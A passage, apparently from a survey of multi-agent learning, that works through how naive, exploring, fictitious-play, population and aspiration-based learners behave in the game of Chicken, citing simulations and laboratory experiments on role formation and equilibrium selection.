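On the rescaled payoffs, s − d is (2 − 3y)/5. If the steps are very small, chance fluctuations average out and the learners follow a smooth path. Choosing the unit of time to absorb the constants gives

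- x′ = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)
- y′ = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x)

where x′ and y′ are the rates of change. Biologists call these the replicator equations and use them to describe how the shares of different types in a population grow or shrink. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, established the link with learning. They gave conditions under which a reinforcement rule from psychology follows the replicator equations in continuous time. When those conditions fail, a second effect, "probability matching", also influences the path. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, checked the link by simulating pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and a zero-sum game. The learners kept closely to the predicted paths.

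Other naive learners follow similar equations. A gradient learner changes x in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Row's expected payoff rises with x at the rate 2 − 3y, so the gradient rule is x′ = 2 − 3y, which is the replicator equation without the factor x(1 − x). Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that rules which look quite different share a term closely related to this gradient. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes Chicken among its test games, uses Q-learning and a policy-gradient method because both approximate the replicator equations in a suitable limit. Some regret-minimising learners also approximate these equations. The learners change at different speeds, but without exploration they all move in the same direction. Row becomes more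 likely to swerve when Column swerves less than two-thirds of the time, and less likely when Column swerves more than that.

### The mixed equilibrium is a saddle

At x = y = 2/3, neither player gains by favoring one action over the other, so the mixed equilibrium is a rest point. Its stability depends on how the players are displaced from it.

If both players swerve less than two-thirds of the time, crashes are common and both learn to swerve more. If both swerve more than that, both learn to go Straight more. Two players with equal probabilities of swerving therefore move together along the line x = y toward the mixed equilibrium. But if Row swerves slightly more than Column, Column has more reason to go Straight than Row has. As Column goes Straight more often, Row gains more by swerving, and as Row swerves more often, Column gains more by going Straight, so their probabilities move further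 apart.

To make this exact, let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) be the log-odds that Row and Column swerve. The replicator equations become u′ = 2 − 3y and v′ = 2 − 3x, so the gap u − v changes at the rate 3(x − y). The player who starts out more likely to swerve therefore stays more likely to swerve, and the gap keeps widening. Close to the mixed equilibrium, a displacement shared by both players shrinks at the rate 2/3, and a difference between them grows at the same rate. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, a rest point that attracts in one direction and repels in another.

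A path that starts almost on the line shows both effects. The quantity x²(1 − x) / (y²(1 − y)) stays constant along any path, so it is possible to calculate where Column is when Row reaches a given probability:

| Row's probability of swerving | Column's probability of swerving | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | −1.29 | −1.26 |
| 0.67 | 0.61 | −0.84 | −0.67 |
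| 0.80 | 0.50 | −1.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | −1.40 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | −1.81 | 0.85 |

At first both learn to swerve more often, and both do better. Once Row's probability of swerving passes two-thirds, Column gains by going Straight, so it starts swerving less often. Row continues toward always swerving, and its expected payoff falls toward −2. Each adjustment Row makes improves its payoff against Column's current behavior, but Row still loses because its readiness to swerve draws Column toward Straight, an effect that a naive learner doesn't account for.

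The line x = y divides the square of starting points into two basins of attraction. If x is larger at the start, Row ends up always swerving and Column always going Straight. If y is larger, they end up the other way round. Gradual learning therefore assigns roles everywhere except on the line itself, even where both players start with the same best reply. (If both players' moves come from one evolving population, that population can only move along the line, and the mixture becomes stable.)

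Both players always going Straight is also a rest point of the replicator equations, because the learning rule cannot reinforce an action that a player never takes. This rest point is unstable because swerving gives a payoff 2 higher than crashing when the opponent always goes Straight. A player who swerves even 1% of the time will therefore swerve increasingly often.

Real learners choose their actions at random, so even a pair that starts on the line soon leaves it. With α = 0.1 and both at 0.5, a win for Row moves Row to 0.45 and Column to 0.52. Column is then more likely to end up yielding, though with steps this large, a few rounds of luck could still reverse the order.

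Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, observed something similar with much more complicated learners. They trained two neural networks to cross a 64 × 64 grid from symmetric starting positions. Each agent got a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every time step. The agent that found the reward first learned to go directly across, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected the agents to share the burden of avoiding each other. They do not say how many training runs they made, so the experiment shows that these roles can form but not how reliably they do.

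### Unequal learners and unequal stakes

If one player learns faster, the boundary still passes through the mixed equilibrium but no longer follows the line x = y. Suppose Row learns four times as fast as Column and both start by swerving half the time. Crashes are frequent, so swerving has the higher expected payoff, and Row shifts toward it faster. Row's probability of swerving passes two-thirds while Column's is still below it, so Row ends up yielding. With Row still starting at half, Column would have to start above about 58% to yield instead.

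Fast learning has the opposite effect when both players start out too willing to swerve. If both begin by swerving 80% of the time, Straight is the better action, and the faster learner takes it up first and wins. Learning faster hurts a player when Swerve is currently the better action, because that player then takes up swerving first.

Unequal payoffs move the mixed equilibrium. If a crash gives Row −10 instead of −4 and Column's payoffs stay the same, Row's gain from swerving becomes 8 − 9y, and the saddle moves to x = 2/3, y = 8/9. If Row starts with a 50% chance of swerving, it now ends up yielding unless Column's starting chance is above about 82%. The player who loses more in a crash therefore usually yields.

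Risk dominance could not choose between the pure equilibria of the symmetric game, but here it selects the one where Row yields. The product of the losses from deviating is 8 × 1 = 8 at that equilibrium and 1 × 2 = 2 at the one where Column yields. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) describes the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the largest basin of attraction. In symmetric Chicken the basins are equal, so which equilibrium the learners reach depends on where they start.

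### Fictitious play and crashing in lockstep

A learner can also track the other player's moves instead of its own rewards. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the other has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the other's probabilities, and chooses the best reply. In Chicken, a player goes Straight if the other has swerved more than two-thirds of the time and swerves if the other has done so less often.

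Suppose that each player begins with a belief of 1/2 that the other will swerve, and gives this belief the weight of one past round. Their beliefs and moves are then identical in every round:

| Round | Belief that the other will swerve | Both players' move | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Swerve | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Straight | −4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Swerve | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | Swerve | 0 |
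| 5 | 0.70 | Straight | −4 |
| 6 | 0.58 | Swerve | 0 |
| 7 | 0.64 | Swerve | 0 |
| 8 | 0.69 | Straight | −4 |

The pattern continues, with a crash every third round. Both players swerve two-thirds of the time in the long run, so their beliefs approach the mixed equilibrium. In this sense fictitious play converges. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) cites the result that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with two strategies each. Shapley's 1964 counterexample, in which the frequencies never settle, is a variant of rock-paper-scissors.

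But the players crash in one round out of three, rather than one in nine as in the mixed equilibrium, and each averages −4/3 instead of −2/3. Their combined payoff of −8/3 per round is lower than in any equilibrium of the single-round game. Each player correctly estimates how often the other swerves but misses that they both make the same move every round. The crashes continue only because the players' beliefs match, not because of any threat.

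The same problem arises in radio networks. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010) analyses two players who each choose one of two channels and would do better on different ones. If their initial beliefs match, both use the first channel, then both the second, and so on. Their beliefs approach a mixed equilibrium in which each channel is chosen half the time, but their expected payoff can be worse than at any equilibrium. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that even in zero-sum games, where fictitious play has its strongest guarantees, the players' moves can be so coordinated that their average payoffs differ from the equilibrium payoffs. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes such miscoordination as a general weakness of fictitious play, especially when both players use it in a game that rewards them for acting differently.

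A single round of different moves ends the lockstep. Suppose Row swerves and Column goes Straight. Row's estimate of the probability that Column will swerve falls further below two-thirds, and Column's estimate for Row rises further above it. Each then has more reason to repeat its move, so the roles are permanent. This happens in the first round if, for example, Row's initial estimate is 0.5 and Column's is 0.7.

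Smaller differences don't always have this effect. If Column starts at 0.52 instead, both beliefs still cross two-thirds in the same rounds, and the players keep crashing forever. They do so because the round numbers in the payoff matrix keep bringing their beliefs back to the same few positions around the threshold. If each player loses 4.1 in a crash instead of 4, the threshold moves to 21/31, or about 0.677, and the same small difference makes the players choose differently in round 17. Column, which was slightly more confident that Row would swerve, goes Straight from then on.

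Random tie-breaking also works if ties occur. Suppose each player starts as if it had seen the other swerve once and go Straight once. Both swerve in round 1, which raises each player's estimate of the chance that the other will swerve to exactly two-thirds. Swerving and going Straight are then tied, so each player tosses its own coin. Half the time they choose differently and their roles are fixed. Otherwise they return to a tie three rounds later and toss again. The chance that they are still making the same choices after ten ties is 1 in 1,024. With a fixed rule, such as always swerving after a tie, they would keep making the same choices. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) applies a method of Young's to show that random choice among tied best replies leads fictitious play to a coordinated equilibrium in simple cooperative games.

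Matched fictitious players are therefore unlikely to crash indefinitely in practice. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) cites Echenique and Edlin's result that mixed equilibria of this kind are unstable under a large class of learning processes, including fictitious play. The exception matters mostly for copies of the same deterministic program with the same starting data, because they have no source of difference.

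### Exploration and the critical temperature

Reinforcement learners usually explore, meaning they sometimes try the action that currently looks worse. In softmax (or Boltzmann) Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate Q of each action's payoff and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ is in the same units as the payoffs. At a very high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a temperature near 0 it nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate.

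Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out where two such learners come to rest. In their continuous-time version, exploration adds one term to the replicator equations. In log-odds the equations for Chicken are

- u′ = (2 − 3y) − τu
- v′ = (2 − 3x) − τv

The new term pulls each player back toward choosing both actions equally often. Ordinary Q-learning follows these equations only roughly, because it updates only the estimate for the chosen action, so it updates the estimates for rarely chosen actions less often. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a frequency-adjusted variant that corrects for this.

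With any exploration at all, two learners in a game with two actions each must settle at a rest point and cannot cycle. One rest point always treats them alike. There x = y, and x satisfies

τ ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2 − 3x.

The left side rises with x and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution, which lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Near this symmetric rest point, a small difference between the players grows at the rate 3x(1 − x) because each adapts to the other, while exploration shrinks it at the rate τ. The rest point is therefore stable when τ > 3x(1 − x). Setting τ = 3x(1 − x) and substituting into the equation above gives x ≈ 0.584 and a critical temperature of about 0.73.

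Below that temperature, two new rest points appear in which the players behave differently. Solving the equations numerically shows how the roles form as exploration falls:

| Temperature | Player readier to swerve: probability | Other player: probability | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 4% |
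| 0.2 | over 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.1% |

As the temperature falls below the critical value, the roles grow continuously but steeply out of the symmetric state. Cooling from 0.73 to 0.70 is enough to separate the players by more than 30 percentage points. Kianercy and Galstyan call this change a continuous pitchfork, after the shape of the graph. Their own Hawk–Dove example has the payoffs T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −3. Since S − P is still 2 and T − R is still 1, the gain from swerving is again 2 − 3y and the critical temperature is the same.

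Equal payoffs at high temperatures are not evidence of cooperation. At τ = 1 each player averages about −0.98, which is worse than the −2/3 of the mixed equilibrium. Exploration keeps the players equal by preventing either from responding sharply to the other, but it also makes them crash in almost one round in five.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same competition between the two forces in a more general setting, where the environment changes with the players' actions. It proves that without exploration, no equilibrium in which every action keeps some probability can attract all nearby paths. Such an equilibrium becomes stable once exploration exceeds the rate at which small deviations grow, which in Chicken is the condition τ > 3x(1 − x). In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection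 damages the environment, an intermediate amount of exploration removed the defecting outcome and led to cooperation from every starting point. That benefit depends on feedback from the environment, which the plain Chicken matrix lacks.

In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues studied randomly generated games with many actions and found a critical exploration rate below which the outcome depends on where the players start. This rate rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) reports a pitchfork bifurcation in a different game, where players compete by choosing positions. It occurs under both gradient learning and independent Q-learning, so this kind of splitting doesn't depend on one particular algorithm.

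### When exploration decides who yields

Designers often have agents explore a lot at first and less over time. Leonardos and Piliouras studied how this affects equilibrium selection. In the stag hunt, if even one agent explores enough and then stops, both end up hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, wherever they started. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome depends on when and how strongly each explores. In one of their examples, the first agent follows the same exploration schedule in two runs, but the agents reach a different equilibrium in each because the second agent's schedule changes.

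Chicken has the same conflict of interests, and the equations above show how timing can settle it. Suppose both players begin at a high temperature, each swerving a little over half the time, and Row reduces its exploration first. Column still swerves less than two-thirds of the time, the threshold above which Straight would be Row's better choice, so Row learns to swerve. Straight then becomes better for Column, which keeps playing it as it cools, so the first player to stop exploring loses. This result depends on the payoffs. If T − R were larger than S − P, the threshold would be below one-half, and the first to stop exploring would go Straight and win.

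A player can lose a winning role in this way. Suppose Row has been going Straight and hardly explores, while Column has been yielding. If Column raises its temperature above about 2.9, it goes Straight more than a third of the time whatever Row does. Row then does better by swerving and eventually switches. If Column then lowers its temperature, the roles end up reversed. Column crashes many times along the way, and a naive learner would not plan this, but a badly chosen exploration schedule could produce it by accident.

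Noisier learners do not necessarily do better in general. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) uses a different rule, in which a randomly chosen player compares its current payoff with what it would have got from the other action against the other player's latest move. The higher the player's sensitivity, the more reliably it then picks the better action. In the paper's Chicken example, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for winning, 0.1 for yielding and 0 for a crash. Two players with a low sensitivity of 2 are in one of the pure equilibria 63% of the time, compared with 91% for two players with a sensitivity of 16. When a player with low sensitivity meets one with high sensitivity, the noisier, less sensitive player gets the higher payoff.

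This happens because a yielding player who goes Straight by mistake loses only 0.1. The noisy player therefore makes this mistake often, and the sensitive player responds to the crash by swerving. The noisy player then holds the better role, and leaving it by mistake would lower its payoff by 0.5. When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve, it often stopped at a moderate value in games of this type, even though higher sensitivity carried no penalty.

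With the payoffs T = 1, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −4, the advantage reverses. A player loses 2 points by making a mistake when yielding but only 1 when winning, so a noisy player gives up the winning role more easily than the yielding one. Against an opponent that always takes the better action, a player with a sensitivity of 1 would win only about 29% of the rounds in which exactly one of them swerves. In the cooling example, by contrast, the player that kept exploring won. A Q-learner responds to the other player's average behaviour, whereas a player under Couto and colleagues' rule responds to the other's latest move. Who benefits from noise therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs.

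### How far the prediction extends to people

All of these learners lack foresight, and experiments suggest that this matters most when the same two people keep meeting. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) discusses two 300-round versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma run by Danieli. When participants kept the same partner, 65% of choices in the last 50 rounds were cooperative. When partners were reshuffled within groups of four after every round, 15% were. Simple learning models predict that cooperation declines with experience. They fit the reshuffled groups much better than the fixed pairs, in which people learned to reciprocate.

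The experiment gives a reason to doubt that two people playing many rounds of Chicken would settle into fixed roles just because naive learners do, although it did not involve Chicken, where going Straight encourages the other player to yield. Erev and Roth argue that simple models become more accurate as the number of participants grows, because each person then has less influence on what the others learn.

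## Learning in large populations: stable mixtures and fixed roles

When the same two learners meet repeatedly, each one's behaviour changes what the other learns. In a large population where agents meet random partners, one agent has almost no influence on what its next opponent will do, so a naive learner is nearly right to treat its opponents' behaviour as independent of its own. The outcome such a population settles on depends on which agents meet each other.

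### One population: the mixture is stable

Suppose that a share x of a single population swerves, that its members meet at random, and that nothing about an encounter marks one of the two as the one who should yield. An opponent then swerves with probability x, so swerving pays 2 − 3x more than going Straight. If the better-paid action spreads through imitation or reinforcement, the share follows

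x′ = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x).

This is Row's equation from the two-player case with y replaced by x. Swerving pays more and becomes more common when x is below 2/3, and Straight does when x is above 2/3, so the population moves to 2/3 from any starting point at which both actions are present. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, point out that the same is true of any continuous process in which the action with the higher payoff becomes more common.

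If two-thirds of the members always swerve and the rest always go Straight, both types earn the same as in the mixed equilibrium, even though no member randomises.

Biologists describe the stability of such a mixture with a concept from Maynard Smith and Price, who introduced the Hawk–Dove game in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any rare alternative. Let E(p, q) be the expected payoff of a player who swerves with probability p against one who swerves with probability q. Then p is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy q, either

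- E(p, p) > E(q, p), or
- E(p, p) = E(q, p) and E(p, q) > E(q, q).

The second condition covers mutants that do as well against residents as residents do. Such mutants spread or die out depending on how they do against other mutants.

Every strategy earns −2/3 against opponents who swerve two-thirds of the time, so the mixture has to pass the second test. It does, because E(2/3, q) − E(q, q) = (2/3 − q)(2 − 3q) = 3(2/3 − q)², which is positive for every q except 2/3. For example, mutants that always swerve earn 0 against each other, while a resident earns 1/3 against them. The two pure strategies fail the first test, because the best reply to each is the other.

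### Two populations: one comes to yield to the other

Now suppose the agents are buyers and sellers, and buyers meet only sellers. Let x be the share of buyers who swerve and y the share of sellers who swerve. Then x and y follow the same equations as the two individual learners, and the mixed equilibrium is again a saddle. One population ends up always swerving and the other always going Straight.

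The payoffs are the same as before, so the difference must come from the matching. If a chance fluctuation lowers the share of swerving buyers from 2/3 to 0.60, the effect depends on who meets the extra Straight players. In a single population, the members meet them, so swerving earns members 0.2 more than going Straight and the share recovers. With two populations, only the sellers meet them, so more sellers learn to swerve. Once 70% of sellers swerve, buyers gain 0.1 by going Straight, and the share of swerving buyers falls further.

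As Arigapudi and colleagues note, a single population behaves in essentially the same way as separate populations if its members can make their move depend on their role in the encounter. In a population where everyone swerves two-thirds of the time in both roles, a mutant that always swerves as Row and always goes Straight as Column earns −2/3 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other. Two such mutants never crash, so they average −1/2 against each other, whereas a resident averages −7/6 against a mutant. The mutant therefore spreads, and the mixture is no longer evolutionarily stable.

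Many groups fall between these cases. Traders may bargain partly within their own village and partly with visitors. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, model this with a parameter κ, the weight of encounters with the other group. Agents use the same action in both kinds of encounter. In Chicken, the gain from swerving for a member of the first group is then

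2 − 3[(1 − κ)x + κy].

Subtracting the corresponding expression for the second group shows that the gap between the groups' log-odds of swerving changes at the rate 3(2κ − 1)(x − y). Encounters within a group narrow this gap, and encounters between groups widen it, so the mixture is stable when κ is below one-half and unstable when κ is above it. The threshold is the same for all Chicken payoffs.

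When κ is above one-half but no higher than 2/3, only one group settles on a single action. At κ = 0.6, for example, one group always swerves, while one-sixth of the other group also swerves because its members still meet each other often enough for crashes to matter. Above 2/3, one group always swerves and the other never does.

Random matching can increase cooperation when each meeting is itself a long repeated game. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 gradient learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose meetings lasted about 10,000 rounds on average. Permanent pairs mostly learned to defect, but when the learners changed partners after every meeting, the whole population eventually learned to cooperate. Reshuffling reduced cooperation in Danieli's experiment, but participants there changed partners after every round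 and so had no chance to reciprocate within a meeting.

### Laboratory tests

Oprea and colleagues tested the two predictions with the payoffs T = 15, R = 9, S = 3 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, two-thirds of players go Straight, rather than one-third. Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had 10, and each session consisted of twenty two-minute periods. Students started each period with a randomly assigned action and could switch as often as they liked, while their earnings accumulated continuously.

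In ten periods, each participant played against everyone else in the session, and in the other ten, only against members of the other half. Participants knew that both arrangements existed but not which one was in use, and the display gave no obvious clue, so they could hardly have coordinated on the change deliberately.

With one population, the share of players going Straight reached about 67% within seconds and stayed there. The share differed between the two groups in a session by about 21 percentage points, which is what chance would produce in groups this small. With two populations, the two groups moved apart, and by the end of a period they differed by about 60 points, or at least three players. Together they then earned 77% of the maximum possible total, compared with 55% under one-population matching, but the earnings were much less equal.

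The separation was incomplete. On average, between one and two members of the yielding group still went Straight, and about one member of the winning group swerved. Oprea and colleagues suggest self-interest as one explanation, since the yielding side had less to gain from keeping to its role. With these payoffs, a player gains 6 by going Straight against someone who swerves but only 3 by swerving against someone who goes Straight. In the matrix with T = 1, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −4, the yielding side has the larger gain, so the winning group might deviate more often.

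Time also affects whether populations settle into fixed roles. In an earlier experiment by Friedman with 10 to 16 rounds per game, two-population play came within one player of fixed roles in just 14% of cases. Even in the later periods of the continuous experiment, participants didn't resume their old roles immediately. The share going Straight jumped at the start of each period and then declined, which Oprea and colleagues interpret as a short-lived vendetta between the groups.

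The random starting actions sometimes put the two groups on opposite sides of the mixed equilibrium, so that Straight was already the better action for one group and Swerve for the other. When Straight was the better action for the group that had won the previous period, that group won again about 90% of the time. When it was the better action for the other group, each won about half the time. When both groups started on the same side of the mixed equilibrium, the start had no detectable effect and the previous winner usually won again. The outcome therefore depended on the starting point, as the theory predicts, but also on the groups' shared history (or a lasting difference in how aggressive their members were).

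Benndorf and colleagues ran the same game with 144 participants, in six sessions with two groups of 12. Every session went through six values of κ in a different order, with 210 seconds for each. The separation below is the share going Straight in the more aggressive group minus the share in the other, over the last minute:

| Weight of the other group (κ) | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
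|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions; about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions; 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The change occurs roughly where the equations predict, but more gradually, and the switching point varies between sessions. At κ = 0.8, the groups sometimes exchanged roles several times within a period. At κ = 1, at least 96% of the winning group went Straight in every session, but in several sessions almost 20% of the yielding group did too. Benndorf and colleagues think some yielders were trying to switch to the equilibrium that favoured them.

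Participants also went Straight less often than predicted when the mixture was stable. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, show that noisy choices would explain both this and the incomplete separation. Noise pulls behaviour toward an even split, so it reduces the share going Straight when the equilibrium share is two-thirds. When the equilibrium share is one-third, the same noise should raise it and produce more crashes than the equilibrium predicts. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later tested 48 variants of coupled games and again found broad agreement with the theory, with some systematic deviations.

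### Agents who judge from a few observations

In these experiments, participants could see the average behaviour of their opponents at every moment. A first-time house buyer, by contrast, knows only a few stories about how sellers bargain. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, ask whether two populations still separate when agents have only a small sample to judge from. In their model, newcomers gradually replace existing agents. Each newcomer observes k random members of the other population and adopts the action that would have done best against them.

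If all newcomers have the same sample size of at least two, the populations still end up in fixed roles. With a sample size of k = 2, a newcomer goes Straight only if both observed opponents swerved, so when a share x of the other population swerves, a share 1 − x² of newcomers swerve. Both populations could remain at x ≈ 0.618, where 1 − x² = x. But if the share of swerving sellers rises one percentage point above this, the share among new buyers falls by about 1.24 points, which in turn raises the share among new sellers by about 1.5 points, and the difference between the populations keeps growing.

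A mix of swerving and going straight can be stable when newcomers differ in how many opponents they observe. Suppose 60% of newcomers see one opponent and 40% see so many that they know the true share who swerve. As long as less than two-thirds of each population swerves, the well-informed newcomers all swerve. Those who see one opponent do the opposite of what they saw. If x is the share of each population that swerves, both populations stay constant when x = 0.4 + 0.6(1 − x), which gives x = 0.625. A one-point rise in swerving among sellers lowers the share among new buyers by only 0.6 points, so the disturbance dies out. Fixed roles are also stable in this example, and the starting point determines which pattern the populations reach.

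For the populations to stay mixed from almost every starting point, fixed roles must be unstable. Suppose that nearly all buyers go Straight and nearly all sellers swerve. A newcomer with a larger sample is more likely to see one of the rare exceptions, but a single exception then carries less weight. Let r = (S − P)/(T − R), the gain from yielding to a player who goes Straight divided by the gain from going Straight against one who swerves. Leaving ties aside,

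- one seller going Straight persuades a new buyer to swerve only if k < 1 + r
- one buyer swerving persuades a new seller to go Straight only if k < 1 + 1/r.

Each of these limits has a sum, found by multiplying every sample size below the limit by the share of newcomers who have that size and adding the results. If both populations have the same distribution of sample sizes, exceptions become more common when the product of the two sums is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. The product can't exceed 1 when r = 2, as in the original matrix, so the payoffs have to be more lopsided for exceptions to spread. If a crash means a loss of 7 instead of 4, r is 5. When half the newcomers see one opponent and half see five, the sums are then 3 and 0.5, and the product is 1.5. Arigapudi and colleagues give an equivalent example, in which almost every starting point leads to the same mixture. In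 Chicken, 63% of each population swerves in this mixture, and about 13% of encounters are crashes, compared with under 3% in the mixed equilibrium.

The conditions are easier to meet when newcomers compare payoffs because they can't see the other side's actions. In the 2022 working paper by Arigapudi and colleagues, each newcomer in effect tries each action k times and keeps the one with the higher average payoff. With k = 2 and the original payoffs, fixed roles are unstable even though everyone has the same sample size. One crash in two trials lowers the winning side's average for going Straight from 1 to −1.5, so swerving looks better. One win in two trials raises the yielding side's average for going Straight from −4 to −1.5, which is better than the −2 from swerving. Each player who departs from a fixed role therefore leads about two in the other population to depart from theirs. Both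 populations settle at about 58% swerving, with crashes in 18% of encounters. With three trials, one win raises the yielding side's average only to −2.33, and fixed roles are stable again.

The working paper also examined 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes numerically. Newcomers who sampled actions ended up in fixed roles in 90% of cases, and those who sampled payoffs did so in about half. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025), in *Statistical inference in games*, find that when agents draw unbiased inferences from samples, strict equilibria remain rest points but may be unstable.

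One objection is that agents with small samples often choose badly and should learn to collect more data. Arigapudi and colleagues reply that markets keep receiving first-time participants, and that people tend to trust small samples too much. They also cite Larsen, whose study of wholesale used-car auctions found that when no bid reached the reserve price, about 35% of the negotiations broke down. This rate is consistent with a stable mixture but doesn't test the sampling mechanism. A better test would repeat the two-population experiment while showing each participant only what their own opponent did.

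### Rare mistakes cannot choose between mirror images

In the models so far, when fixed roles are stable, the starting point determines which assignment of roles the population reaches. Another approach adds rare mistakes to find where the population spends most of its time in the very long run. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and a separate paper by Young that year developed this idea. Agents usually move toward the better action but occasionally choose another one at random. Enough simultaneous mistakes can push the population from one equilibrium to another. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that takes the most mistakes to leave. This equilibrium is called stochastically stable.

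In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter goes for the stag only if at least two-thirds of the others are likely to do so. In a population of 20, seven mistakes are enough to end stag hunting, but ending hare hunting takes 14. If each hunter errs 1% of the time, 14 simultaneous mistakes are over a hundred trillion times rarer than seven, so the population ends up hunting hare almost all the time. Kandori and colleagues proved that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in this way in every symmetric two-action game with two symmetric strict equilibria.

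Chicken is outside that theorem because its strict equilibria are asymmetric. Suppose 20 buyers go Straight and 20 sellers swerve. If seven sellers go Straight by mistake, that is more than a third of the sellers, and the buyers' best reply changes to Swerve. If the buyers adjust before the sellers correct themselves, the roles reverse. The other route, in which buyers swerve by mistake, takes 14 errors. Once the roles are reversed, seven mistaken buyers are enough to switch them back. The two equilibria are equally hard to leave because exchanging the populations' names turns one into the other, which is also why risk dominance failed. The population therefore spends half of the very long run in each.

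Rare mistakes favour fixed roles over the mixture when agents otherwise best-respond to large samples. If the populations differ, mistakes also determine which one wins. If buyers lose 10 in a crash instead of 4, they swerve as soon as more than one-ninth of sellers go Straight. Three mistakes by sellers can then end the arrangement in which buyers win, but ending the one in which buyers yield still takes seven mistakes by buyers, so buyers yield in the long run. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq argue that making one of two competing populations stronger doesn't always worsen coordination.

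Unequal error rates have a similar effect. If yielding buyers err 2% of the time and yielding sellers 1%, seven simultaneous mistakes are over a hundred times as likely among the buyers. The arrangement in which buyers yield breaks down that much more often, so the more error-prone population wins most of the time.

However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. With populations of 20 and a 1% error rate, seven of the 20 yielding agents make a mistake in the same round only about once in 1.5 billion rounds, so over any realistic period the populations keep whichever roles they first settled into.

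## How learners with memory or aspirations reach mutual cooperation

Two learners that only compare the past payoffs of each action end up in fixed roles, with one swerving and the other going straight, because the one that swerves gets −2 and would get −4 by going straight. A learner can avoid this without opponent shaping, which tries to steer the other player's learning. It can move away from actions whose payoffs fall below its aspiration level, or it can base its next move on the last round. Either method can lead a pair to swerve in every round, but they sustain this cooperation in different ways.

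### Learning from satisfaction and disappointment

In 1955 Bush and Mosteller proposed a psychological model of learning by reward and punishment. In 2002 Macy and Flache adapted it to Chicken, the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008), Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated Macy and Flache's simulations and worked out the mathematics behind them.

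Each player has an aspiration level A, the payoff that separates satisfaction from disappointment. After each round it calculates a stimulus

s = (payoff − A) / (largest distance between A and any of T, R, S and P),

which lies between −1 and 1. Let p be the probability of the action it has just taken, and l a learning rate between 0 and 1. Then

- if s is positive, p rises by l · s · (1 − p)
- if s is negative, p falls by l · |s| · p.

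A player needs to know only its own action and payoff. Suppose both players aspire to −1, halfway between S and R. The stimulus is then 2/3 for winning, 1/3 for mutual swerving, −1/3 for yielding and −1 for a crash. With l = 0.5 and an even chance of swerving at the start, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Row | Column | Row's probability of swerving afterwards | Column's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
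| 1 | Straight | Straight | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Swerve | Swerve | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | Straight | Swerve | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Straight | Straight | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Swerve | Swerve | 0.80 | 0.86 |

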